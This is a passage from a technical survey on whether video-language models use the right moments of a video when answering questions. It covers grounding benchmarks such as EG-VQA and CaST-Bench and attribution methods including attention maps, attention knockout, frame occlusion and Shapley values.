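Alternatively, the models may never have represented the event in enough detail to use it. They worked from features produced by frozen vision encoders, and Xiao and colleagues suggest these were too coarse to tell one frame from another. Such a model would answer from the setting and the people in it, and it would hardly matter which part of the video the frames came from. Showing people only frames from outside the annotated moment would help separate the two explanations. If they still answered well, the evidence must extend beyond that moment.

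Xiao and colleagues then trained the models to concentrate on one part of the video. This raised FrozenBiLM's grounded accuracy to 17.5% and its ordinary accuracy to 70.8%, but leaving out the annotated moment still lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points. The result may not hold for newer models or for questions about shorter events. When Liu and colleagues removed the frames critical to their questions about very brief events, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy roughly halved.

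### Newer models that write their own intervals

Recent models can write start and end times as text, so researchers no longer have to infer intervals from attention, but the gap between answering and localising remains. In *EG-VQA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several open 7-billion-parameter models on NExT-GQA.

| | Correct answers | Mean IoU | Grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
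| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| VideoChat-R1 | 75.6% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 77.9% | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| EG-Reasoner | 78.7% | 32.6% | 23.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a lower grounded accuracy than FrozenBiLM, although its mean IoU was more than twice as high. Longer intervals would explain both differences, since they cover more of the annotated moment but also more time outside it. VideoChat-R1.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than its predecessor, VideoChat-R1, but its grounded accuracy was less than half as high, so better answers don't require better intervals. Even EG-Reasoner, which Huang and colleagues trained to give evidence, grounded only about 30% of its correct answers.

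EG-VQA has 11,838 open-ended questions about 2,067 videos. For each piece of evidence, the model has to give a time interval and describe what happens in it. GPT-4o wrote the questions, answers and evidence from time-stamped video descriptions that people had checked and corrected. Two other models then reviewed every item, and people settled the disagreements. In a final audit of 1,000 items, people accepted 93.2% unchanged, corrected 2.4% and removed 4.4%.

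The annotated intervals come from existing divisions of the videos into events, so they aren't fitted to particular questions. They average 34 seconds in videos of about three minutes. A model that cites only the five seconds needed to answer a question may therefore get no credit.

To score the evidence, Huang and colleagues match each predicted item with at most one annotated item. A match requires a minimum IoU and a minimum similarity between the two descriptions, which a language-embedding model measures. If P is the share of predicted items that have a match and R is the share of annotated items that have one, then:

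EG-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model gives three items, the annotation has two, and one pair matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and EG-F1 is 0.4. At the lower IoU threshold of 0.3, the first example's prediction of 5 to 25 seconds could match the annotation, but the prediction of 14 to 16 seconds could not. NExT-GQA's rule accepts the shorter prediction and rejects the longer one.

The table shows how the scores change as the matching rule becomes stricter. Every evidence column requires an IoU of at least 0.3. The answer score gives half credit for partly correct answers. The human results come from 200 questions.

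| | Answer score | Evidence: interval only | Interval and loosely similar description | Interval and closely similar description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.0 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.0 | 41.9 | 25.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| EG-Reasoner | 42.7 | 48.0 | 28.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.6 | 25.2 | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 15.8 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

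Two proprietary OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna (since replaced), had almost the same answer score, but GPT-5.6 Luna marked intervals far more accurately. This is one of the clearest signs that answering and localising are separate abilities in current systems.

The headline EG-F1 scores understate how well the models localise. Huang and colleagues average three settings, two of which require closely similar descriptions, and get 10.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.3 for people. But people's score falls from 84.6 to 47.7 when the similarity threshold rises, even though their intervals stay the same, so much of the penalty is for wording. The interval-only scores, 41.9 against 89.5, are a better guide to localisation.

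A combined score has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues multiply each answer's score by an evidence score, which is based on IoU times similarity. A fully correct answer whose one piece of evidence has an IoU of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.7 gets only 42 out of 100. The best model, EG-Reasoner, averages 7.1, and people average 33.8.

EG-VQA is much harder to answer without the video than the multiple-choice benchmarks are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer score fell from 28.0 to 4.4 when the video was removed and to 2.0 when it was replaced with an unrelated one. EG-Reasoner's score fell from 42.7 to 9.6 and 6.8, respectively. Like other tests that alter the whole video, these do not show whether the answers depended on the cited intervals.

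Training also affected the answer and interval scores differently. Ordinary fine-tuning on EG-VQA's annotations raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average interval score from 13.9 to 20.3 but lowered its answer score from 28.0 to 24.5. Reinforcement learning without a reward for evidence raised the answer score to 36.2 but the interval score only to 15.8.

### Marking objects as well as times

*CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) requires still more precise evidence. Its 2,066 questions concern causes and effects in videos that average 14 seconds. A model has to choose among six options, give the time interval of each relevant event and draw boxes around the people or objects involved.

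To check whether the benchmark's annotated evidence was needed, Zhang and colleagues masked the annotated regions and gave the video to a video-language model. If the model still answered correctly, they discarded the question, because the evidence was incomplete or the model had reached the answer another way. Together with a text-only filter and human review, this left 40% of the original questions. The masking step makes clues outside the annotated regions less likely, but it relied on only one model.

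Zhang and colleagues call a correct answer faithful if the model's boxes and times overlap sufficiently with the annotated ones, and spurious if none of its evidence does. The threshold is low, at 0.1, but overlap is the IoU in time multiplied by the average IoU of the boxes, so an interval with an IoU of 0.3 and boxes with an average IoU of 0.3 would score 0.09 and fail.

| | Correct answers | Correct and "faithful" | Correct and "spurious" |
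|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 7.6% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 12.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3% | 2.8% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.1% | 0.3% | 40.8% |

People answered 91.9% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues give no human score for the boxes and intervals, so it is unclear how high a model could reasonably score on them.

The labels "faithful" and "spurious" are stronger than the test can support. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with human annotation shows that evidence is plausible rather than faithful, and the same applies to what Huang and colleagues call evidence faithfulness. A model may have used the right event but drawn a poor box. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they discuss why larger models in several families have higher spurious rates. The spurious rate also tends to rise with accuracy, because each extra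 correct answer from a model that draws poor boxes adds to the rate.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the annotated evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 75.6% and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 71.9%. They take this as a sign that finding the evidence is the main bottleneck. But the evidence included written descriptions of the events as well as times and boxes. Another model had removed statements that revealed the answer from the descriptions, but the tested models could still read what was happening. The gain therefore combines help with finding the event and recognising it. Giving the models only the times and boxes would separate the two.

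*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires systems to outline the evidence in still images. The best system scored 45.5 out of 100 on a joint measure of answers and outlines. In that system, GPT-5.4 wrote a text prompt and a separate model, SAM 3, drew the outline, so the outline cannot directly show which pixels GPT-5.4 used.

*Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar task for videos of 5 to 200 seconds, with time segments and outlines that follow each object. It also has a multiple-choice version for models not trained to write out locations, which is useful because a model may be able to find the evidence but not report its location in the required format.

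### Models trained to localise

Other research tests localisation without asking the model for an answer. In *TimeLens2*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained open models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters to return every interval that matches a description or question. They call this task "the video analogue of citation" because it lets users check what a model tells them.

Zhu and colleagues built most of the training data with other models. One model captioned long web videos, and another wrote queries from the captions. Two further models then independently located each query in the video, and the result was kept only if their two sets of intervals had an IoU above 0.9. After a check that the clip matched the query, a larger model adjusted the start and end times. This process reduced about 735,000 candidate labels to 93,000. It removes many errors, but not those that both locating models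 make.

TimeLens2-8B had a mean IoU of 58.6% on a corrected version of Charades-STA, a benchmark of short home videos, compared with 40.5% for GPT-5 and 52.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it scored 18.1 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was trained from. Long first-person recordings remain difficult, and its mean IoU on Ego4D-NLQ, a benchmark of such recordings, was only 19.0%.

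These results are strong evidence that small models can find events in a video. They do not measure the gap between answering and localising, because the models did not have to answer any questions. They also do not show that a model that can find a moment on request uses that moment when it answers a question.

Zhu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on successive versions of the data. Removing unreliable labels in two steps raised its mean IoU on the QVHighlights benchmark by 1.9 and 1.0 points. Adjusting the start and end times of the final 93,000 labels then raised it from 63.0% to 68.8%. Part of a high score therefore comes from placing the boundaries where the benchmark's annotators would.

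### Correct intervals for the wrong reasons

The concern that models learn typical interval positions and lengths predates most of the models discussed here. Jin and colleagues cite 2020 work by Otani and colleagues that found such shortcuts in localisation benchmarks. Jin and colleagues tested for them again, but only in open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The test used the original Charades-STA labels, where a typical query is "another person is fixing a doorknob" and a prediction counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled interval is at least 0.5. With every frame replaced by black, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave an interval for 12% of the queries. After fine-tuning on 2,400 annotated examples, it did so for 78%. Time-R1 and TimeZero, two public models that other groups had trained from the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for high IoU, gave intervals for 80% and 97%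 of the black videos.

Most such answers are presumably wrong, but a rule that always answers "0 to 10 seconds", without using the video, gets about 32% of Charades-STA queries right, two thirds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 48.0%. Any localisation score on the benchmark needs this baseline next to it, just as an answer score needs a blind baseline.

Part of the improvement from training comes from finding the event rather than guessing. Jin and colleagues trained their own version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an IoU reward, which raised its accuracy by 13.6 points. Of the queries it newly got right, it still got only 4.5% right with a black video, and the fixed window solved 26%, compared with 32% of all queries. When Jin and colleagues moved an event to another part of the video, the public models' intervals also followed it more often than the original model's did. However, in a separate test of the models'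 confidence, they needed the event's frames no more than before training.

The choice of annotators can matter as much as the choice of model. The TimeLens team re-annotated Charades-STA, and 870 test queries appear word for word in both the old and new sets of labels. Jin and colleagues scored the same predictions from nine versions of the 7-billion-parameter model against each set. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The public models trained with IoU rewards beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B under the old labels but only matched it under the new ones.

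Much of the disagreement comes from how long the annotators made their intervals. A 3-second prediction centred on an 8-second annotation has an IoU of 0.38, and so does a 21-second prediction with the same centre. Both count as wrong, although the model has found the event.

TimeLens-8B, the predecessor of TimeLens2, shows how large this effect can be. It scored 41.7% under the original labels, below the model it was trained from. When Jin and colleagues kept the centre of every prediction but set every length to 8 seconds, the score rose to 67.8%, level with the 67.7% of TimeZero, one of the best public models under those labels. TimeLens-8B had often found roughly the right place but scored poorly because its predictions differed in length from the original labels.

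## Attention maps and attention blocking

The first NExT-GQA tests took time intervals from attention weights, assuming that a model answers from the frames it attends to most. Anyone who can run an open model can read these weights, so attention maps are an easy way to guess which frames mattered. Attention blocking takes more work. It cuts chosen links between tokens and measures how the answer changes. Both methods require access to a model's internals, so all the video models studied this way are open, and most have about 7 billion parameters.

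### How a frame heat map is made

Each layer of the language model has several attention heads, which work side by side. In every head, the weight that token q places on token j is:

α(q→j) = softmax over j of (query of q · key of j / √d + M)

The dot product measures how well the two tokens match, and M is the causal mask. To make a heat map, researchers choose a query token, often the last one before the answer. They add up its weights on all the tokens of a frame t, then average over the L layers and H heads:

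map(t) = (1 / LH) × the sum of α(q→j) over all layers, all heads and all tokens j in frame t

With eight frames of 144 tokens, this reduces 1,152 weights per head to eight numbers.

An attention map depends heavily on how it is computed. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages the raw scores over heads before applying the softmax. If one head gives two frames scores of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, averaging the scores first puts 99% of the weight on the first frame, while averaging the weights after the softmax puts 63% on it.

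Many maps are scaled to show each frame's share of the attention on the video, which hides how little attention the video gets in total. If all the frames together receive 8% of the weight and one receives 4%, the map shows 50% for that frame. Liu and colleagues found that attention to visual tokens was low in most layers of Video-LLaVA-7B, although these tokens made up most of the input.

### Large weights and small contributions

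A weight is only half of what a head passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token q as a weighted sum:

output(q) = Σ α(q→j) f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, and f is the head's value transformation followed by its output transformation. If f(xⱼ) is close to zero, the token contributes almost nothing, however large its weight. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a single head and the garden video, treating each frame as one token.

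| Source | Weight | Length of f(x) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame at second 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Frame at second 20 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Frame at second 35 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Question text | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A heat map of the three frames would give 80% of the colour to the frame at second 5, but the frame at second 20 contributes 13 times as much. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) has a similar example, in which a vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes more than a vector of length 1 with a weight of 1.0.

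This happens in practice, at least in text models. In BERT, an older language model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the tokens separating passages received very large attention weights but contributed little, because their transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens. For ordinary words it was −0.06, and vector lengths were typically within about 22% of the average, so a map of ordinary words is less distorted. Frame tokens could resemble either group. A contribution's length can also differ from its effect on the answer, since contributions can cancel out and later layers may not use them.

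### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence and then uses attention to combine the results. The paper first compared each word's attention weight with the effect of leaving that word out. The average Kendall rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the predicted class.

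They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. The average correlations were 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent networks, but 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it. Frame tokens similarly contain information from earlier frames.

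In a second experiment, they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction hardly changed. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment. The model had learned to compute its attention weights together with the rest of its parts, but Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for each text, which left a lot of freedom to find alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one.

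They proposed four tests. The first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01, so those datasets could not settle the question. The second measured how much the weights varied between training runs. The third gave the learned weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On a medical dataset, that model scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal ones. The fourth trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention weights. These weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's alternatives had, and the simpler model usually performed worse with them than with the originals.

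So learned attention does contain information about which words are useful. But frame attribution depends mainly on whether removing a highly weighted input changes the answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the weak correlations between attention weights and the effect of removing inputs.

More recent work on text models also gives reason for caution. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), prompts forbade a language model to use a certain word. Its attention to that word in the instruction was almost the same when it obeyed (0.012) as when it failed (0.011). The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal and not a direct indicator of whether the model uses the information.

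### Removing the most-attended frame

Some video researchers still treat attention maps as evidence of why a model answered incorrectly. *APPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, gives an example in which a model is asked what a kitten does when a blue cat turns its head for the second time. The model answered incorrectly and gave little attention to seconds 16 to 21, where the answer appears. The paper attributes the error to the low attention, but both could result from the model not recognising the event.

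Liu and colleagues compared an attention map with the effect of removing frames. They call the frame with the most attention the anchor frame, and found that its position depended mainly on the model. It was usually the first frame in Video-LLaVA and the seventh in LLaVA-NeXT-Video. When they replaced the anchor frame with a black one, the same position still got the most attention, so the map cannot have been highlighting that frame's content.

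They then let LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B encode all the frames normally but blocked attention to one frame's tokens in decoder layers 1 to 31. The questions came from VideoHallucer, a benchmark that tests whether models make claims the video does not support.

| Frame blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.12% |
| The anchor frame | 29.29% |
| A random frame | 26.61% |
| Frame 4, which is not the anchor | 25.30% |

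The model did slightly better without the frame it attended to most, and slightly worse without the others. This is good evidence against treating the most-attended frame as the most useful one. Removing that frame must still have changed some answers, because accuracy changed, so the frame had some influence. The differences are only about 2 points, for one older model. Average accuracy also can't show whether the attention map was right for a particular question. A closer equivalent of Jain and Wallace's test would compare two rankings of all the frames in each video, one by attention and one by the effect of removing each frame.

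Attention sometimes follows the content. Kim and colleagues mapped attention from single words in the question and found that "begins" attended to an object at the start of a video and "ends" to objects at the end. Liu and colleagues averaged attention over all the text after the video, which could hide such differences between words and show mainly the model's preference for certain positions.

### How attention blocking works

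Attention blocking, or attention knockout, comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), a study of how text models recall facts. To stop one token from attending to another, researchers set the matching entry of the mask M to −∞, as the causal mask already does for later tokens. The remaining weights must still add up to 1, so they grow. If a token puts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three others and researchers block the first, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

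Kim and colleagues measure the effect as a relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

change = 100 × (p with the block − p without it) / p without it

If the probability of the hose option falls from 0.90 to 0.63, the change is −30%.

Blocking attention between two positions can fail to isolate them because, according to the 2023 study of text models, information may already have passed between them in an earlier layer. Kim and colleagues therefore usually block nine neighbouring layers at once. When they blocked only one, the probability barely changed.

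### From the frames through the question to the answer

Kim and colleagues mainly studied a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, an open image model that they had fine-tuned on video. They used five tasks from TVBench, a benchmark designed to stop models answering from a static scene, and kept only the questions the model got right. They also tested a 13-billion-parameter version and two other open models, Mini-InternVL-4B and VideoLLaMA3-7B.

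The table shows how the probability changed in the 13-billion-parameter model on one task, telling an action from its opposite. "Last token" means the position from which the model predicts its answer.

| Centre of the blocked layers | Frames to question blocked | Question to last token blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −1.2% | −1.8% |
| 6–10 | −16.7% | −2.0% |
| 11–15 | −29.1% | −4.6% |
| 16–20 | −9.2% | −21.7% |
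| 21–25 | −0.3% | −28.4% |
| 26–30 | −0.2% | −5.7% |
| 31–35 | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| 36–40 | −0.2% | −1.9% |

Information from the frames enters the question, which here includes the answer options, in the early-to-middle layers and reaches the last token in later layers. Most of the text information that reaches the last token comes from the correct option.

To test whether this route was enough, Kim and colleagues cut every direct link from the frames to the last token and kept the other links only in the layers where they had mattered. With 42% of its attention links left, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% on TVBench, compared with 51.5% before. When they removed the same number of links at random, it scored 40.1%.

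A heat map taken from the last token alone can therefore miss the frames that produced a multiple-choice answer. In the garden video, information from second 20 might move into the words "refills it with the hose" in layer 12, and from those words to the last token in layer 22. The map would show only what moved directly from the frames to the last token, which may be almost nothing.

Attention maps from the last token are less misleading when the question has no answer options. Kim and colleagues found that, in this case, video information combined with the question at the last token. As the model generated a longer answer, the verbs it had already produced began to carry the information instead. The right query token therefore depends on the answer format and on how much of the answer the model has generated.

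Information also passes between frames. Kim and colleagues blocked each frame's tokens from attending to earlier frames in either the first or the second half of the layers, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. They had kept only questions the model answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%.

| Task | Loss, first half blocked | Loss, second half blocked |
|---|---|---|
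| An action or its opposite | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Order of actions | 20.2 | 0.7 |
| Order of scenes | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Direction of movement | 44.8 | 1.7 |
| Counting moving objects | 60.8 | 1.2 |

The examples given for the first three tasks have only two options, so a model that guessed would lose about 50 points. The model lost less than that on these tasks, so it still got most questions right without any exchange between frames in the first half of its layers. Direction and counting depended much more on this exchange.

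Because of this exchange, even a heat map taken from the correct option could point to the wrong frame.

### Do frames need to exchange information?

Gou and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave four open 7-billion-parameter models 32 frames per video and blocked one kind of attention in every layer. Blocking attention between frames, or between the patches within a frame, had little effect, but blocking attention from the text to the video had a large effect. It left LLaVA-Video with only 48% of its original score on EgoSchema, a benchmark of three-minute first-person videos. Its accuracy was then about 28%, compared with 20% for guessing.

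The choice of layers cannot explain the disagreement. Gou and colleagues blocked attention in every layer, including the first half that mattered so much in Kim and colleagues' results, so their block should have done at least as much damage. The choice of layers does matter for Gou and colleagues' finer tests, which blocked only four layers at a time and may have let some information through.

The benchmarks are a better explanation. Besides EgoSchema, Gou and colleagues used Video-MME and MVBench. Lee found that putting shuffled frames back in order made little difference to most models on Video-MME. A model that doesn't need the order of the frames probably doesn't need much exchange of information between them either. Kim and colleagues' own results support this. On Video-MME, blocking the exchange hurt performance much less on questions about spatial perception than on questions about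 actions. The effect was also smaller on a benchmark of long videos, whose questions contain more descriptive detail.

The choice of questions also contributes to the difference. Kim and colleagues used only questions their model had answered correctly, so its accuracy could only fall. Gou and colleagues counted all questions, so new correct answers could offset lost ones. If a model scored 60%, then lost a fifth of its correct answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones, its score would fall by only 6 points.

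On the action task, the links between question and frames mattered more than the links among frames in Kim and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, as Gou and colleagues also found. The largest drop was 29.1% when the question could not attend to the frames, and about 11% when the frames could not attend to one another. VideoLLaMA3-7B showed the reverse, with largest drops of 18.5% and 65.1% respectively, so which links matter more varies between video-language models.

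The two teams also agree that the video matters little in the later layers. Gou and colleagues found that text needed little access to the video after about 60% of the layers. Removing the video tokens from LLaVA-Video after layer 18 lowered its Video-MME score only from 62.4% to 62.0% and left its MVBench score unchanged. An attention map that weights all layers equally therefore includes many layers where attention to a frame hardly affects the answer.

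### Answer options as the main entry point

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the text receives information from the video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 16 frames and asked them to choose the correct one of two Italian descriptions. The descriptions differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. The team then blocked attention from one part of the text at a time to the frames, in all layers. The table shows how often this changed the models' choices.

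| Text blocked from the frames | Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.2% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| First option | 17.6% | 14.6% | 24.6% | 19.1% |
| Second option | 15.0% | 10.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Instruction and both options | 26.4% | 21.6% | 23.8% | 20.1% |
| Answer | 8.4% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

Blocking the options had the largest effect. Within them, nouns were among the words that relied most on the video.

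The accuracy figures are stronger evidence. On causal questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 62% from the text alone and 81% with the video. Blocking the instruction and both options lowered its accuracy by 15.5 points, most of the 19 points the video had added. The answer tokens still had direct access to the frames, but this made up for little of the loss.

The small effect of blocking the instruction is less informative, because the instruction was always "Choose the correct description" and gave the model nothing to look for. Kim and colleagues used real questions. In their direction and counting tasks, information about the object passed first to the question and then to the correct option.

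Testa and colleagues also tested descriptions that differed in the order of events, but these results are hard to interpret. When they compared the probabilities of whole sentences, the models scored 43% and 44% with the video, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they asked the models to answer A or B instead, the scores were 77% and 73%. Sentence scoring favoured certain time words regardless of the video. For descriptions containing "while", the largest group, it was right only 13% and 17% of the time.

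### Tracing an object

*CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced objects instead of whole frames. It replaced the tokens that covered an object with an average image token, and compared this with replacing randomly chosen tokens. On open-ended questions, the video version of LLaVA-NeXT kept 17.3% of its correct answers after an average of 354 object tokens were replaced, and 89.3% after 900 random tokens were replaced.

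The random tokens are a useful control, but the selection of questions partly guaranteed the result. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly at first and incorrectly once they masked the object. The experiment shows that the information for these questions is mostly in the object's own tokens, but it can't show how often models need the object they are asked about.

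Zhang and colleagues then blocked attention from the last token to the object's tokens. Accuracy fell by 29 to 32 points, much more than Kim and colleagues' results for multiple-choice questions would suggest. The format probably explains the difference, since the model had to complete the phrase "The object is" and there were no answer options to carry the information.

Blocking everything except the object lowered accuracy by 97 to 99 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reads the wider scene before it uses the object. But they describe the blocked tokens as "all tokens except the object", and if those include the question, the last token also lost access to the question. This condition also blocks far more tokens than the other condition.

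They also tested whether attention maps can identify useful heads. From each frame's share p(t) of a head's attention to the video, they calculated an effective number of frames:

effective number of frames = 1 / Σ p(t)²

The number is 1 if all the attention goes to one frame and 8 if it is spread evenly over eight. Zhang and colleagues selected heads that attended to widely spread frames and amplified their output. Across the six combinations of model and frame count, the best of six layer ranges gained between 0.2 and 2.4 points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-VL on TempCompass, a benchmark of temporal understanding. Most of these gains are small enough that picking the best of six ranges could account for them.

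### Damage from the block itself

As with black frames, part of the effect may come from the edit itself and not from the lost information. When Kim and colleagues removed links at random from VideoLLaMA3-7B, its TVBench score fell from 55.2% to 22.2%. Guessing gives 25% with four options and more with fewer, so the model had probably stopped working normally. LongVA, however, did better on EgoSchema when Gou and colleagues blocked certain layers.

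Replacing tokens has similar risks. Zhang and colleagues tested a 34-billion-parameter video model on yes/no questions. Its accuracy was 11.7% after they replaced 304 object tokens, 29.7% after they replaced 100 random tokens, and 1.8% after they replaced 13 tokens whose vectors were unusually long. Unless the published table contains an error, a small edit anywhere was enough to make the model fail on these questions.

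### From groups of tokens to single frames

Most of these experiments block large groups of tokens, such as all the frames or everything outside an object. They show the route video information takes through a model, but not whether the answer to the garden question came from second 20 or second 35. Liu and colleagues blocked single frames, but chose them by attention or position rather than by whether they showed the evidence.

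To test the evidence in the garden video with this method, researchers would have to block attention from both the text and the later frames to the tokens for seconds 18 to 26, starting in the first layer. They would then have to repeat the test on an equally long stretch elsewhere in the video. Even then, the test would not isolate a single frame in Qwen2.5-VL, because the model merges frames in pairs.

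## Occlusion and Shapley scores for individual frames

Researchers can also score a single frame without looking inside the model, by removing it from the input and measuring how the answer's probability changes.

The simplest version is leave-one-out occlusion. Let N be the set of all sampled frames, and let v(S) be the probability of the answer when the model sees only the frames in S. Then:

occlusion score of frame i = v(N) − v(N without i)

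This is the comprehensiveness score applied to one frame at a time, and it needs only one extra run per frame.

Suppose a model receives four frames of the garden video, from seconds 5, 12, 20 and 35. It gives the hose option a probability of 0.9 with all four frames and 0.3 with none. The frames at seconds 5 and 12 make no difference. The other two could matter in either of these ways:

- **Either frame suffices.** The model can answer from the refilling at second 20 or from the full bucket at second 35. Removing one of them leaves the probability at 0.9, so both score 0.
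- **Both frames are required.** The model recognises the refilling only by comparing the two frames. Removing either one lowers the probability to 0.3, so both score 0.6.

In the first case, leave-one-out gives no credit to any frame, although the video raised the probability by 0.6. In the second, the frames' credits add up to 1.2, twice what the video added. The first problem is likely to be common, because neighbouring frames look alike. *VADER* (2026), which describes a method for reducing unsupported answers, notes that other frames in a long video can easily compensate for a masked one.

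### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the reward of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are frames and the reward is v. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) gives the standard formula, where n is the number of players:

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Adding the frames one at a time, in some order, gives each frame a credit equal to the change it causes. Averaging a frame's credit over all possible orders gives the same Shapley value.

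If either frame is enough, the frame at second 20 contributes 0.6 when it is added before the frame at second 35 and nothing when it is added after, so its average contribution is 0.3. If both are required, it contributes 0.6 only when it is added after the frame at second 35, and its average is again 0.3.

| | Seconds 5 and 12 | Second 20 | Second 35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices, leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
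| Either suffices, Shapley | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both required, leave-one-out | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Both required, Shapley | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(N) − v(no frames). The blind probability of 0.3 is therefore not credited to any frame.
- **Symmetry:** two frames that make the same difference to every set of other frames get the same credit.
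- **Dummy:** a frame that never makes a difference gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if the reward is the sum of two rewards, so are the credits. This lets researchers subtract a frame's score for one answer from its score for another.

Shapley values find the right frames in both cases, but they can't tell whether the frames replace or complete each other.

Calculating Shapley scores exactly requires running the model on every subset of frames, which means 16 runs for four frames, about 65,000 for 16 and about 10⁵⁴ for 180. Researchers therefore estimate the scores by sampling. They can average each frame's effect over a limited number of random orders in which frames are added, or use KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs on sampled subsets. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* explains, KernelSHAP mostly samples very small and very large subsets, where the effect of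 a single frame is easiest to see.

### Testing frames in pairs

Removing seconds 20 and 35 together lowers the probability by 0.6 in both cases, so comparing this drop with the drop from each single removal separates them. The frames were substitutes if removing either one alone left the probability unchanged, and the model needed both if removing either one alone already lowered it by 0.6.

An interaction index turns this comparison into a score. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, start from the following quantity for frames i and j and a set T of other frames:

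δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

If either frame suffices, δ is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6. If both are required, δ is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = +0.6. The index averages δ over random orders of the frames, where T is the set of frames that come before both i and j.

A score near zero is still ambiguous. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) points out that such scores measure synergy minus redundancy, so frames that partly duplicate and partly complement each other can score zero.

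The number of pairs also grows quickly, to 16,110 for 180 frames. Dhamdhere and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating interactions only among inputs with high individual scores. For video, those scores should not come from leave-one-out, which would drop the redundant frames that the interaction index is meant to find.

### What replaces a removed frame

Many models take a fixed number of frames, so researchers have to replace any frame they remove, often with a black one. *READ* (2026) uses the average of the clip, and *When, Where, and Why* (2026) blurs the frame heavily. Others repeat a neighbouring frame (temporal freezing) or insert a frame from another video.

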